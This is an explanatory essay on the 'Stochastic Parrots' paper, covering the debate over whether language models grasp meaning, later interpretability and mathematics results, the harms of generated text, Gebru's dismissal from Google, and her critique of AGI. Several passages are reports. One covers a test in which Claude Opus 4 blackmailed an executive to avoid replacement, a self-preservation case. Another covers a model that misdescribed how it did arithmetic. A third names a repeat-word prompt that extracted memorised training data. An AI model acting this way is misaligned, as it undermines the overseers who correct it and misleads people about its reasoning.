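The complaints about climate damage, wages and copyright would be just as strong if language models understood every word they produced. But another part of *Stochastic Parrots* seems to depend on the models not understanding. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no access to meaning, that readers find meaning in its output anyway, and that people get hurt as a result. The models have changed a great deal since 2021, so some of these harms may no longer follow.

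### The octopus and the cable

The claim about meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which Bender wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

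Small talk goes well, because it rarely depends on facts about the islands. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

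They defined meaning as a relation, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that people can use *e* to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is an expression, and wanting the listener to open a particular window is an intent. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. The argument has four steps.

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language, above all to speakers' intentions.
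2. A language model's training text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a link from data that show only one end of it.
4. A model trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

*Stochastic Parrots* added the claim that people interpret language by guessing what the speaker believes and wants, even when there is no speaker. Bender and colleagues wrote that generated text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They defined a stochastic parrot as a system that joins word sequences according to probability "without any reference to meaning".

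### Where critics attack the argument

Some critics reject the definition of meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argued that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. People learn what a quark or a prime number is without perceiving one, and text is full of relations between concepts. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference, the thing a word picks out, and sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A text-trained model's representations are meaningless if meaning is only reference, but they can carry some meaning if it includes sense.

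This part of the dispute is partly about how to define "understanding". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with expressions. Bender and Koller had already argued that a definition without anything outside language would ignore what people use language for.

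The second step has held up least well. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and accepted that other data, such as photographs paired with captions, could teach some meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warned that their argument therefore does not support strong predictions about models that also receive other kinds of training. Developers now train chatbots on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so a finished chatbot is not a language model in Bender and Koller's sense. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) treats this change as support for Bender and Koller, because developers added the kind of data that the two had said was missing.

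The dispute over the third step is about how much text reveals about the world. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may inherit reference in much the same way, having learned from that community's writing. The octopus is also a doubtful stand-in for a modern model, because it overheard only two islanders, while a web crawl contains many descriptions of bears and rope by people who have encountered them. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the analogy between the octopus and a model is only implicit in the argument.

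*A Formal Limitation* still defends a weaker version of the third step. It proves that a system trained on expressions without their context learns impoverished representations of what speakers intend. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a complaint about the heating or a request to close the window. But calling the representations "impoverished" implies that the system learns something.

Another reply compares models with deafblind people. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited the deafblind writer Helen Keller to argue that concepts don't require any particular sense. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) objected that the comparison dehumanises disabled people. That is a moral objection and doesn't address his claim about concepts. Bender and Koller's paper has a better reply. It cites research showing that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German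 from it, and that children learn language by attending to things together with other people. Keller could do this with her teacher through touch.

In a 2022 survey, taken before chatbots became popular, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What the experiments found

By 2021 there was good evidence that models did well on language tests by exploiting surface cues. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions. It had relied on which words tended to appear with the right answer. Bender and colleagues concluded from such results that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and that large models might be passing the tests by using cues like these.

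The results were fair evidence about BERT, but later experiments contradict the general claim. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the board or the rules, yet only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. It did almost as well on games with an opening the team had removed from its training data, so it wasn't just repeating memorised games. The team could also read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to flip a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

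Charles Jin and Martin Rinard found something similar with Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Their model developed an internal record of what a program was doing at each step, and altering the record changed the output accordingly. The programs it wrote were also shorter on average than those it had learned from. The experiment comes close to a test that Bender and Koller called ridiculous, in which a model trained only on Java code has to run a program. But Jin and Rinard's training text included examples of inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller accepted as a partial link to meaning.

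Large commercial models also contain such structure. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it started the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model still predicted one word at a time, but its prediction depended on a plan for a later word.

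Another of the team's results looks more like parroting. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum while separately working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is how people usually explain addition in writing but not how the model had calculated the sum.

This kind of evidence has limits. The Anthropic team gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they were studying their own company's product. Bias probes also do poorly on realistic text, which is another reason not to generalise from a few clear examples.

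The mathematical results of late 2026 are harder to explain away. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it only continuously. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the main result. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released another disproof that passed Lean, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major problem in optimisation.

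The model could not have copied either result from its training text, because nobody had solved the problems before. Nor could a persuasive style have helped it, since Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. The results also contradict Bender's claim, in a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with only two plausible options at each. A system that chose at random would get every step right about once in 2¹⁰⁰ (1.3 × 10³⁰) attempts. A checker can reject the failures, but no company could afford to generate that many, so the model must choose far better than chance.

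So models do not succeed only through surface cues, and they can model at least small worlds, such as a game board. The results leave open whether a model intends to communicate, since it could write a correct proof or represent a board internally without any such intention. Bender and Koller's formal argument also still holds, but it covers only models trained solely on text, so it applies to few current products.

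### What the paper's authors say of the phrase now

Gebru still uses it. In 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an October interview with a Chinese news site, she said that companies had added many fancy things to models like GPT-3 without changing the underlying mechanism. She thinks nobody should rely on the output, even when it is true. She gives no weight to former employees of AI companies who say that models may now understand, and wants them to publish papers, data and code and give other researchers time to check their claims. A proof in Lean partly meets that standard, at least for mathematics.

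Bender has become more opposed to the whole industry. In the encyclopedia-style article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) wrote that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies, and classed language models among machines for generating synthetic media. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advised writers to describe systems by what people build or use them to do. In August, Bender (2026) promoted a newsletter about leaving an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI.

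Mitchell seems closer to that middle ground. Her 2026 essay is titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, which does not by itself contradict the 2021 paper, because that paper applied the phrase to language models, not to AI in general. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *margaret mitchell artificial general intelligence is just vibes and snake oil*, she called deep learning a "massive paradigm shift in what we were able to do". According to TIME, her work at Hugging Face focuses on maximizing the benefits of open-source AI and minimizing its harms, a job that makes little sense for someone who thinks the technology should simply be resisted.

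Some sympathetic readers have narrowed the phrase "stochastic parrots". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, takes it to mean systems that produce fluent text "with no informed intention and operate without accountability". He found the claim about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he preferred "stochastic flocks" to the parrot image for agents.

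### Which harms need a weak model?

In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) argue that critics should stop disputing whether language models work and instead ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". The harms in *Stochastic Parrots* can similarly be sorted by what happens to each as models improve.

| Harm | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|
| Fluent error | Fewer errors, but readers may check less |
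| Stereotypes in generated text | Depends mostly on the data and post-training |
| Mass-produced extremist propaganda | More convincing text at the same price |
| Leaked personal data | Probably worse if the model memorises more |
| Text for which nobody answers | No change |
| Attachment to a machine that imitates a person | Probably stronger |

Only fluent error clearly depends on weak ability, and even that problem shrinks more slowly than the error rate. If a system gives *N* answers, a share *e* of them wrong, and readers catch a share *c* of the mistakes, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) mistakes get through. If 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong and wary readers catch 80% of the mistakes, they miss 20. If a better model gets 2% wrong, but its readers have relaxed and catch 10% of the mistakes, they miss 18. Bender and colleagues described this effect in machine translation, where smoother output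 hides the clues that a sentence has been mistranslated.

澎湃新闻 asked Gebru about an American report of such an error at sea. According to the report, a military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and forces were preparing to board it when an officer discovered the mistake. Gebru called the case a perfect illustration of a stochastic parrot and said two countries had nearly gone to war. The reported facts are less dramatic, since the officer stopped the boarding before it happened. The case is also weak evidence about whether language models understand, and better evidence about the people who prepared to act on an unchecked report, because human analysts who understand every word have written false intelligence reports too.

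A model that understood more would be more dangerous as a tool for extremist propaganda. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) relied on a study by McGuffie and Newhouse, who got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such text, so that each newcomer seems to have joined a crowd of like-minded people. The study demonstrated the method but did not document an actual case of recruitment. Post-training can make a chatbot refuse such requests, but a group can download an open model and train it to stop refusing.

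Language models can leak personal data because they memorise some of their training text. Bender and colleagues cited research in which this information was easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones, and said that the risk doesn't depend on how coherent a model's text seems. Post-training didn't remove the risk. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200, partly by telling it to repeat one word forever. OpenAI could block that method, but the passages would still be stored in the model.

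### Who answers for the text?

Bender and colleagues connected the risks of generated text to the fact that it can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". This argument is stronger than the one about meaning and doesn't depend on it. An employer can be liable for what an employee tells a customer, even though the employee understands what she is saying. Fining a chatbot would serve no useful purpose even if it understood just as well.

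The paper's test of accountability, given in a footnote, is whether the system "or the organization deploying the system" is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. Under this test, an organisation can be accountable for a model that does not understand its output. Salvaggio adds that a chatbot's text carries the intent of the company that built it, even though the model has no message of its own.

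Gebru fears that companies will deny responsibility for what their chatbots say. In October, she asked whether a company whose chatbot says something dangerous to a child will claim that the chatbot said it and the company did not. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement travel, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay, without having to decide whether the chatbot had understood the question.

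It is harder to hold anyone accountable for generated text when nobody can identify its source. A company can't easily deny responsibility for a chatbot on its own website, but someone who uses a model to write a thousand anonymous posts can. Bender and colleagues suggested watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that would identify generated text. Watermarks help only if the developer adds them and the user doesn't remove them, so they are least likely to work on the people who most want to hide.

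### Is imitating people a bright line?

*Stochastic Parrots* ends with a warning about applications that "aim to believably mimic humans", and calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". A bright line usually means a prohibition, but the rest of the sentence requires only that developers understand the effects well enough to block foreseeable harm.

Companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, are the clearest test of the warning. A program doesn't have to be sophisticated for people to become attached to it. Bender and Koller noted that people became attached to ELIZA, a 1966 program that followed simple rules, even when they knew what it was.

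In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which let users talk with invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking with the characters. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. Later that year the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, before any court had decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

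Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may have contributed, though a company can also fail because serving its users costs more than they pay. The bankruptcy exposed another risk of intimate conversation with a product. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026), state attorneys general objected to a sale that would have included what users had told their characters. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for under-18s' accounts and data.

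Research on users gives a more mixed picture than the lawsuits do. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with halting suicidal thoughts. Those are the users' own accounts, and people harmed by the app may have stopped using it before the survey. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. The team randomly assigned the style of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the link with loneliness may partly reflect lonely people using the chatbot more.

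A ban on imitating people would therefore deprive some users of something they value. It would also prohibit harmless uses, such as a synthetic voice for someone who can no longer speak. The evidence better supports the narrower demand to study the effects before release. A company that offers children a simulated friend can foresee that some of them will be in crisis, and can test its replies to them.

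Bender and colleagues were right to single out imitation, but the harm did not happen quite as they described. They worried that readers would mistake generated text for the words of someone accountable. Character.AI showed users a notice in the chat saying that everything the characters said was made up. Such a notice can correct a false belief about who is speaking, but it does little for a teenager who knows a chatbot friend is artificial and depends on it anyway.

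## What happened at Google, and can companies fund their own critics?

Many readers heard about *Stochastic Parrots* in the news before they read it, because Google had tried to keep its researchers' names off the paper. The dispute ended Gebru's job in December 2020 and raised the question of whether a company can pay people to study the harms of its own products.

### From submission to departure

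In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody from the Ethical AI team, which Gebru led with Margaret Mitchell, was invited, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). That month Gebru asked Bender whether she had written about the ethics of such models, and they decided to write about it together. They and five co-authors, four of them from Google, met the 7 October deadline for FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, about the draft that month. He replied that it wasn't his area but that he would learn from reading it.

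On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, was allowed to read her the objections but not to send them. By her account and her notes from the time, the objections were that the paper was too bleak, that it treated some topics casually, and that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls described. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how to revise the paper. Kacholia answered on 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had complied.

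Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to prepare her team. The other went to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research and their allies. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity, since no leader was accountable for acting on them, and to look for pressure from outside the company.

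Kacholia replied on the evening of 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the mailing-list email were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru had already heard the news from a member of her team.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the mailing-list email and Dean's 3 December email to staff. The table compares the two sides' accounts.

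| | Gebru and her co-authors | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Google's system approved the paper before submission, and the press and policy staff had known of it for two months. | Reviewers got one day's notice instead of two weeks, and the authors submitted without waiting for them. |
| Objections | Nobody would say who had raised them or discuss changes. | A team from several departments found the paper below standard and told the authors why. |
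| Conditions | She asked for an explanation and offered to drop her name. | She demanded the identity of everyone consulted, and their exact feedback. |
| Departure | Google fired her. | "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." |

The accounts of the review are compatible. Dean himself wrote that the paper "was approved for submission", so somebody at Google cleared it, perhaps too quickly.

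The departure is harder to judge because the email containing Gebru's conditions had not been published, as Data Center Dynamics noted. Both sides agree that she offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her terms. She had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday, according to an early report by MIT Technology Review (2020). Google instead made her departure immediate and cited her conduct, which it would not have needed to do if it were only accepting a resignation. "Dismissal" is the better word for what happened on 2 December, although Gebru was the first to mention leaving.

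### Were Dean's objections right?

Dean told staff that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Outsiders can most easily check his claim against the version published in March 2021, but that version differs from the one Google reviewed.

The published text covers efficiency better than Dean's description suggests. Bender and colleagues list several methods of shrinking a model, including training a small model to imitate a large one, and they cite a workshop on efficient computing and tools for measuring energy use. But they say little about how much energy such methods had saved, and the emissions figure in their main example later proved to be 88 times too high. Dean had good reason to doubt that section. However, nobody could have cited the correction in 2020, because it came out in April 2021 in the paper by Patterson and colleagues, which Dean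 co-authored.

His complaint about bias is more justified. Bender and colleagues discuss filtering data and briefly suggest further training, but they hardly mention the techniques researchers had developed to reduce bias in finished models. A reviewer could fairly have asked for a paragraph on these.

Gaps like these usually lead to a revision, which Gebru had offered to discuss. According to the timeline Bender and colleagues later presented, FAccT's main reviewers assessed the paper without knowing who wrote it and finished before the story broke, and the conference accepted it on 22 December.

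It remains unclear who at Google decided to block the paper, or why. Simonite's sources offered several explanations. One employee said resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising, and Google was already using a language model in search. Others suspected rivalry with internal teams that worked more closely with product managers. Gebru had also clashed with managers over diversity, and some colleagues found her confrontational. Google said managers had withheld the written feedback because they feared she would circulate it.

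### The reaction

By 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020). The letter asked Google to explain the review and commit to academic freedom. By 15 December over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported in an interview with Gebru. No Tech For Tyrants campaigned for people to refuse recruitment by Google, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

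In an essay in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Gebru's supporters Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio compared Google's conduct with the way American institutions have disbelieved and discredited Black women since the 1700s. Gebru had described similar treatment. She said that when she was about to become a manager, Bengio had to pass on a question from his superiors about whether she knew she could be fired. The history makes discrimination a plausible explanation for Google's conduct, but it can't show what these particular managers were thinking.

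After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said the firing followed her complaints about race and gender equity. Both statements could be true, since a company can enforce a real rule more readily against a critic.

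*Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*, in The Hill, reported that Pichai had promised a review of Gebru's departure. NDTV reported that Google afterwards said it would grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. Dean apologised for how the company had handled the exit, but not for the exit itself. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics. Gebru had asked for accountable leaders and an open review process. Grading executives on diversity goals partly met the first request, but more input from lawyers and product teams would make the review process less open.

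David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, resigned over the affair, according to AI News (2021). Bengio left for Apple. FAccT dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies AI's effects on society, refused $60,000 in funding from the company.

### Is the paper about size, and is it one-sided?

Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli researcher on language processing, was one critic who was not defending Google. He endorsed most of the paper and urged people to read it. But in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) argued that it was wrong to focus on model size, because a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce racist text. He worried that readers would conclude small models were safe.

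Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that, in that case, the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't automatically diverse, and gives no reason to prefer a small one of equal quality. He is right about bias and largely right about energy, since some very large models take less energy to train than smaller ones. But he went too far in writing that "not a single criticism" concerned size. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that larger models leak more personal data, and their warning about documentation debt also concerns size. One reader pointed out that a large model is harder to study because it takes more hardware to run.

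Goldberg's other objection was political. He thought the authors wanted models to reflect the world as it should be, and that they presented this as the only option. He argued that a model that has never seen a slur can't detect one, and that a historian who uses a model to study old newspapers needs it to have learned their prejudices. Several readers replied that the section he was criticising only lists what could go wrong *if* a model's text reaches people. Goldberg later added that this reading was possible and would remove most of the disagreement.

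The published text supports the replies on slurs. Bender and colleagues criticise a filter for deleting pages by gay and transgender writers, and they want training data to include groups that have reclaimed slurs. They openly take sides on who should benefit from research, preferring projects that help "those historically most marginalized", but they don't discuss the case for a model that simply reflects its sources. However, a web crawl doesn't accurately represent how people use language, so training on one without changes isn't neutral either.

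*The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (Lissack, 2021) was much harsher. Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, had already said publicly that Gebru's separation from Google was appropriate. Working from a draft that circulated in December 2020, he complained that the authors disguised advocacy as research, hid their assumptions and listed harms "as if benefits did not matter".

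Lissack was right about the genre. Bender herself described the paper in her slides as a "survey/position paper" with no new data. The published version doesn't use that label, but phrases such as "we advocate" make its purpose fairly clear. His comparison with Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data, is unfair because anyone can check the sources in *Stochastic Parrots*, while looking up Stapel's references would not have exposed his fraud.

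Some of the 12 hidden assumptions Lissack lists also don't fit the published version well. One is that environmental costs can never be offset, but Bender and colleagues acknowledge offsets and renewable power and explain why they think these are not enough. Lissack also said that the draft left out efforts to make models more efficient, but the published version covers them. The draft's table of environmental costs is missing from the published paper, so the authors evidently revised that section.

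His point about benefits is the strongest. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but they examine only one benefit at any length, automatic captions for deaf people. They suggest that better captions may not require larger models, which is reasonable but doesn't address uses such as tutoring, programming or translation. A paper about risks needn't measure every benefit, but if it doesn't, it can't establish that the field should change direction, because that depends on the benefits as well as the risks.

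### Does industry money change the results?

Gebru noted in an interview with MIT Technology Review that, after she left Google, some people compared technology companies with tobacco companies that had censored research. A company can also influence research by choosing which questions to fund, and its employees may avoid a topic without anyone telling them to.

Besides blocking one paper, Google intervened in others. Later in December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Simonite describes a complaint by Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, that company lawyers had changed another paper on language models by playing down the problems and removing references to Google's own technology.

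Studies of the whole field show how much it depends on companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) examined 100 influential machine learning papers. The share with corporate authors or funding rose from 43% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% a decade later, and only 1% of the papers discussed possible harms. Corporate money can't fully explain that omission, because many of the papers without it didn't discuss harms either.

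There is better evidence from medicine that funding affects findings. In a review of drug and device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI companies could skew published findings in a similar way even if every paper they published were honest. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 studies of its products find harm. If the company publishes 15 of those and 45 of the other 50, only a quarter of the published studies will report harm.

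But Gebru's own career includes a counterexample. When she and Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, she worked for Microsoft, one of the companies they criticised. A product manager questioned her about the study, and that was all. Her laboratory promoted a newspaper article about it on its homepage. Microsoft kept its researchers fairly separate from its business. Guessing gender from faces was also presumably worth less to Microsoft than search was to Google, so critics on a company's payroll may be safest when they study something that earns it little.

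Insiders can also fix things that outsiders never see. A quiet conversation between Gebru's team and an engineer led Google to remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies, which had defaulted to "he" for an engineer. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers, while competitors sold theirs more widely.

In 2020 Gebru wanted legal protection for ethics researchers at companies, outside oversight of their employers and more independent research, so that scientists had "more choices than just DARPA", the US military's research agency, "versus corporations". She did not want companies to stop employing ethics researchers. She also rejected a simple contrast between companies and universities, having faced the same racism and sexism in both.

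### An institute outside the companies

Gebru founded DAIR a year to the day after she left Google, with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent that much on research and development roughly every 70 minutes in 2020.

One of the institute's first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid-era segregation persists in South African townships. Its researchers have also worked with data workers, as in the Noema essay and the Data Workers' Inquiry. A technology company would have little reason to fund this research and would be embarrassed by some of it. DAIR still depends on funders, though. Foundations have their own priorities, and the Kapor Center's money comes from a software fortune. DAIR's staff also can't look inside a company's products as Gebru's old team could.

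Gebru now argues that companies harm research by influencing the questions researchers ask, as well as by blocking papers. In her 2026 interview with Scientific American, she blamed a "corporate-driven agenda" for research that assumes unlimited data and computing. She advised young scientists to question incentive structures and ignore companies' hype. A small budget can force researchers to be inventive, but some questions about the largest models require the largest computers, which few independent groups can afford.

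### Bad news from the laboratories

AI companies now publish some findings that reflect badly on their own products. In June 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it. It tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs. OpenAI worked with MIT on the trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier. Google's managers in 2020 would probably not have welcomed either result.

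A company's incentive to disclose problems depends on the subject, however. A laboratory that reports that its model resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario also shows that the model is capable and that its staff are careful, which may help it with customers and regulators. It gains less by disclosing where its training data came from or what its contractors pay their workers, and most companies still disclose very little about training data. Court filings made public in November 2025 alleged that Meta had dropped a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

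Outsiders can check much of what a laboratory publishes. Anthropic, for example, released the code for its blackmail test, so other researchers could repeat it and vary the scenario. But outsiders can't count the studies that a company never released, or see what its lawyers cut from the rest. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they know the results. In April 2021, some founding editors of a journal on AI ethics proposed a more modest step, asking industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Until companies adopt something similar, the public will learn about blocked research mostly through lawsuits and leaks. Somebody posted on Reddit, for example, the version of *Stochastic Parrots* that Google had reviewed.

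## Why does Gebru reject general-purpose AI and warnings of extinction?

Gebru objects to the goal that companies pursue as well as to their influence over research. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres gave two independent reasons to oppose the race to build AGI. First, they argued that a system meant to do everything has no defined task, so nobody can show that it is safe. Second, they traced the wish for AGI through seven linked movements to eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who has children.

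### A system without a pass mark

In *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) explained the engineering argument by comparing speech recognition with ChatGPT. A speech recogniser receives a recording and should return the words in it, so anyone who has the recording can check the result. ChatGPT accepts almost any request and can return almost any text. She added that no engineer would design one vehicle to carry a single person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land and by sea.

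AGI is even harder to test because its builders don't agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines it differently, as an AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked, but they have nothing to do with whether a system is safe.

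An open-ended product is hard to certify because its untested uses could fail at any rate. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on the uses that make up 90% of its requests and finds that it fails 1% of the time. With the other 10% untested, the overall failure rate could be anywhere between 0.9% and 10.9%, and further tests of the same uses won't narrow the range much. In general, the upper limit is the sum of each tested use's share of requests multiplied by its failure rate, plus the untested share. The company can't know the untested share before release, because users keep inventing new uses.

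This supports a narrower conclusion than Gebru and Torres drew. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes them as calling current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". But a system that nobody can certify for every use may still be safe for some uses. A computer processor has no single task either, so aviation regulators approve the aircraft systems that contain it.

### Whisper's invented sentences

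Gebru's main example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. Doctors use software built on it to write up consultations. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran it on interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, and with people who did not. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. In one case a speaker talked about a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. (In Gebru's retelling the umbrella is a necklace.)

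A rate of 1% matters in a long conversation. If a consultation has 100 segments and each has an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Gebru pointed out that a doctor can't check a suspicious sentence if the software has deleted the recording.

Yet Whisper is an odd example of an undefined task, because transcription has a right answer. That is why Koenecke and colleagues could count the times Whisper made up text. The case is better evidence for another of Gebru's claims, that large models bring faults that older tools didn't have. Whisper predicts likely words, much as a language model does, and can keep writing when no one is speaking. It made up text more often in recordings with long pauses, which people with aphasia often need.

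A defined task also makes such faults easier to repair. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that three of the 20 "attention heads" in the part of Whisper that writes text accounted for more than 75% of its inventions on recordings without speech. Retraining those three heads cut the inventions by over 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech.

### A machine that diagnoses

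In the same February 2026 interview, Gebru said that a radiology tool needs a specific purpose and suitable data, and that building something like "a superhuman doctor" makes no sense. A study Microsoft later published in Science comes close to contradicting her. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

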